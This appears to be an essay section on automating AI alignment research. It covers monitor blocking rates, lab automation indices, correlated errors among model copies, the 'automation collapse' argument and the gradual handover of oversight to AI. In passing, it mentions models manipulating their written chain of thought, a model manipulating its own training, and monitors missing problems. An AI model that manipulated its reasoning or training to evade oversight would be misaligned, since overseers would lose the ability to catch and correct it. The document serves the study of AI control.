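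The number of problems an AI monitor finds doesn't show how many it misses. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions it analysed from August 2026. That could mean the agents almost always behaved well, or that the monitor missed many problems.

AI can take over proposing experiments early, even if its suggestions are uneven. A researcher can reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes, so one good idea in ten may make the list worth reading. If the AI chooses which experiment to run without her approval, a mistake wastes the whole experiment. Proposing and choosing therefore need separate tests, even though a researcher might do both in the same meeting.

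Choosing an agenda is harder still. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists it among the tasks where human judgment is unreliable, because it requires deciding whether each line of research is worth pursuing and whether together they cover enough ground. If the agenda leaves out an important danger, all of its experiments can succeed without anyone noticing the gap.

A decision to deploy a system draws on all the earlier work, and a mistake may leave no chance to try again. People should therefore hand over this decision last, if at all.

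### How laboratories report automation

AI companies have begun to report the degree to which they have automated their research, much as Leike's approach would suggest. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. It splits a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times, and rates each task from 0 to 5.

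| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

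In September 2026 Anthropic used this scale for its new R&D Automation Index. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3. According to Mint, to reach level 5 Claude would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

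The rise since February is probably real, but the exact figure deserves little weight. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to its post on the index. So much of the work is at level 3 that a slightly looser definition of leading could raise the 26% a great deal. The figure also doesn't account for the importance of the work, and one decision to deploy a model may matter more than a thousand programs.

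In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

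Even the intern needs a lot of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed much of the work that requires judgment, so the results are better evidence about tasks with clear outcomes than about research in general.

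OpenAI's other figures show a similar division of labour. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn calls this three days of research output, but it measures only how long the agents ran. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people do nearly all the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it. But OpenAI says directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy systems.

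Both companies measured their own AI research as a whole, of which alignment is a small part. Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly and to bring in outside evaluators, which should make the trend easier to trust. A separate index for alignment research would still be much more useful for judging the bootstrapping plan.

Companies still use single thresholds, however. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the model scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, because one respondent had never directly answered whether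 the model could probably replace such a researcher within three months. A survey this small is poor evidence for such an important claim. Separate results for each task would at least have shown which parts of the job the model couldn't do.

### Judgment inside every task

Leike's approach assumes that people can hand over the routine work and keep the judgment. One commenter on his essay doubts that people can separate the two, giving the example of an agent that writes a new codebase and has to decide what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. A plot that leaves out the odd results can change a team's conclusion, even though people rarely think of these choices as research decisions.

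Suppose a project involves 200 small judgments and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It has only a 13% chance of getting them all right. If just ten of the judgments affect the conclusion, it has a 90% chance of getting those ten right. A reviewer who can identify those ten can check them alone instead of all 200.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests making agents point out their important decisions to reviewers. That would help with choices the agent recognises as important, but some of the worst mistakes will be in choices it never considered, such as a file name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested.

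A laboratory can still estimate how much these hidden judgments matter without finding each one. Its researchers could redo one project in twenty without seeing the agent's work, then compare the conclusions. The share of projects with different conclusions would roughly indicate how often the agent's choices change the result. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that the agent and the researchers both made, but those mistakes would also occur if people did all the work.

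The objection therefore shows that a laboratory should test AI on whole projects as well as on separate tasks. Repeating whole projects makes delegation more expensive. But the objection doesn't show that delegation can't work, because people regularly hand work to colleagues without checking every small judgment.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Human colleagues make different mistakes and can correct one another, while copies of one model share many of their blind spots.

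A standard formula shows how quickly the value of extra copies runs out. If n copies are equally reliable and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r, their average opinion is worth as much as this number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten copies are worth about 2.7 independent opinions, a thousand are worth about 3.3, and no number of copies is worth more than 3.4.

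A laboratory that tests each task separately can overlook this problem. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of its experiments, and an AI reviewer misses 10% of serious errors in tests. If the two make mistakes independently, 0.5% of experiments contain a serious error that the reviewer misses. But if half of the agent's errors come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all of those, and the figure rises to 2.75%. Both systems might still have passed their own tests, because the reviewer was tested on errors from other sources.

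*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that shared errors can also come from human reviewers or from a common theory. For example, ten papers might each conclude that the next model is safe while relying on the same theory of how models behave. The links between errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

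One remedy is to use different companies' models for research and review, and to have people repeat some of the work. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still share many mistakes. A laboratory can measure part of this overlap by planting errors and counting those that both models miss. It can then choose the pair with the smallest overlap. This should help a lot with familiar kinds of error, but researchers can't plant errors they haven't thought of.

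### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Even if every task passes its test, the laboratory needs a reason to trust the combined result. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 essay published by the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this point by comparing two ways to automate safety research. In one, people write the method for producing a safe AI, and AI fills in the details. In the other, AI invents the method, and people judge it by testing the models it produces.

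If people let AI invent safety methods and tests pick out the good ones, without understanding the methods themselves, their confidence depends on the claim that the whole arrangement, including the AI researcher, its tools and the tests, would catch an unsafe model. People designed that arrangement, so it is in effect a human-written safety method, and they need an argument for why it works. This is the "collapse" in the title. People could avoid it by studying the AI's methods and reasoning directly, but that becomes harder as the ideas get less familiar.

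The same reasoning applies to delegating research task by task. Finding each step of a long project safe doesn't establish that the whole project is safe. All five tests above could come out well even if the laboratory had no argument that code, transcripts and experiments of this kind would reveal a misaligned model.

The essay's conclusion is milder than its title suggests. It accepts that automation could make research much faster, but argues that people should examine the arrangement as carefully as any other safety method. It also recommends looking for versions with less automation. For instance, instead of an AI that freely designs experiments to provoke misbehaviour, developers could train one that only rewrites conversations until another model behaves badly. Such a system would be easier to analyse and secure, and a weaker model might be enough. These are good reasons to delegate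 narrow tasks instead of whole projects.

When AI systems do narrow tasks, people still have to combine the results. Debate between AI systems suits claims that follow logically from smaller claims, because a judge can examine one disputed step. A safety assessment, however, has to combine many uncertain results that may share errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing scalable oversight methods cannot do this satisfactorily.

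The paper suggests that AI could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which could be much easier for people to review. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much information they preserved. But if the original studies shared a mistake, the new ones would probably repeat it, because this test rewards agreement with the originals.

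### Handing over the checking

As AI does more research, people have more to check, and eventually a laboratory will want to hand over the checking as well. *Automation collapse* describes this as a further level of automation, in which people trust AI to know when it is right. It connects this level with "deference", a term from earlier work by Joshua Clymer and colleagues.

Clymer returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, which is one of the sources for the research programme that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines. Early in that programme, people set the goals and assemble the safety assessments. Later they act more like a funding body that judges the results of its grants. They hand over the main responsibility for research once AI agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks.

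The words "all relevant" bring back a single threshold, much like Carlsmith's alignment MVP. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the AI. Most real evaluations do some of both. As long as people can judge the research, they can work with an AI that they trust for only some tasks. Once they can no longer judge it, they have to rely on what they know about the AI, and that knowledge has to cover every task they delegate to it.

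A laboratory can also hand over checking to AI gradually. People might review every result at first, then one in ten, then one in a thousand. They might also let AI check code years before it checks safety assessments. This makes it less likely that everything depends on a single decision. But at some point human checks stop affecting the outcome, because the reviewers can't tell good work from bad or see too little of it to notice a problem. The silent approvals that He and colleagues found at a software company suggest that a laboratory could reach that point without deciding to.

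Leike told Filan that people should always stay in control in some way, even long after they can no longer understand everything that AI does. He thought this might require very different skills from those of today's alignment researchers. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for automation that keeps people involved, but warned that reading AI's chain of thought, one of the main ways to supervise it, was becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that advanced models can now manipulate this written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without it. A person who follows only the outline of a project might notice that the project has the wrong goal, but would probably not notice that its summary leaves out the most important result.

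A laboratory could refuse to make the final handover and do research only as fast as people can check it. That is the safest choice if human understanding is enough to align each new system. But aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow. If so, a laboratory that insists on human checks has to stop before building a system whose alignment depends on such arguments, and it can't make its competitors stop too.

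The threshold for the final handover is narrower than "human-level". The AI has to judge alignment research at least as reliably as the people it replaces, and report its judgments honestly. Its coding speed and its ability to run a research project alone don't matter. When an error could be catastrophic, the time saved counts for very little, so the AI must leave no more undetected errors than people would. This is close to Leike's 2026 standard of a model that researchers trust more than themselves. Researchers would have to gather the evidence for that trust on work they can still check, because after the handover only the AI could tell whether it had met the standard.
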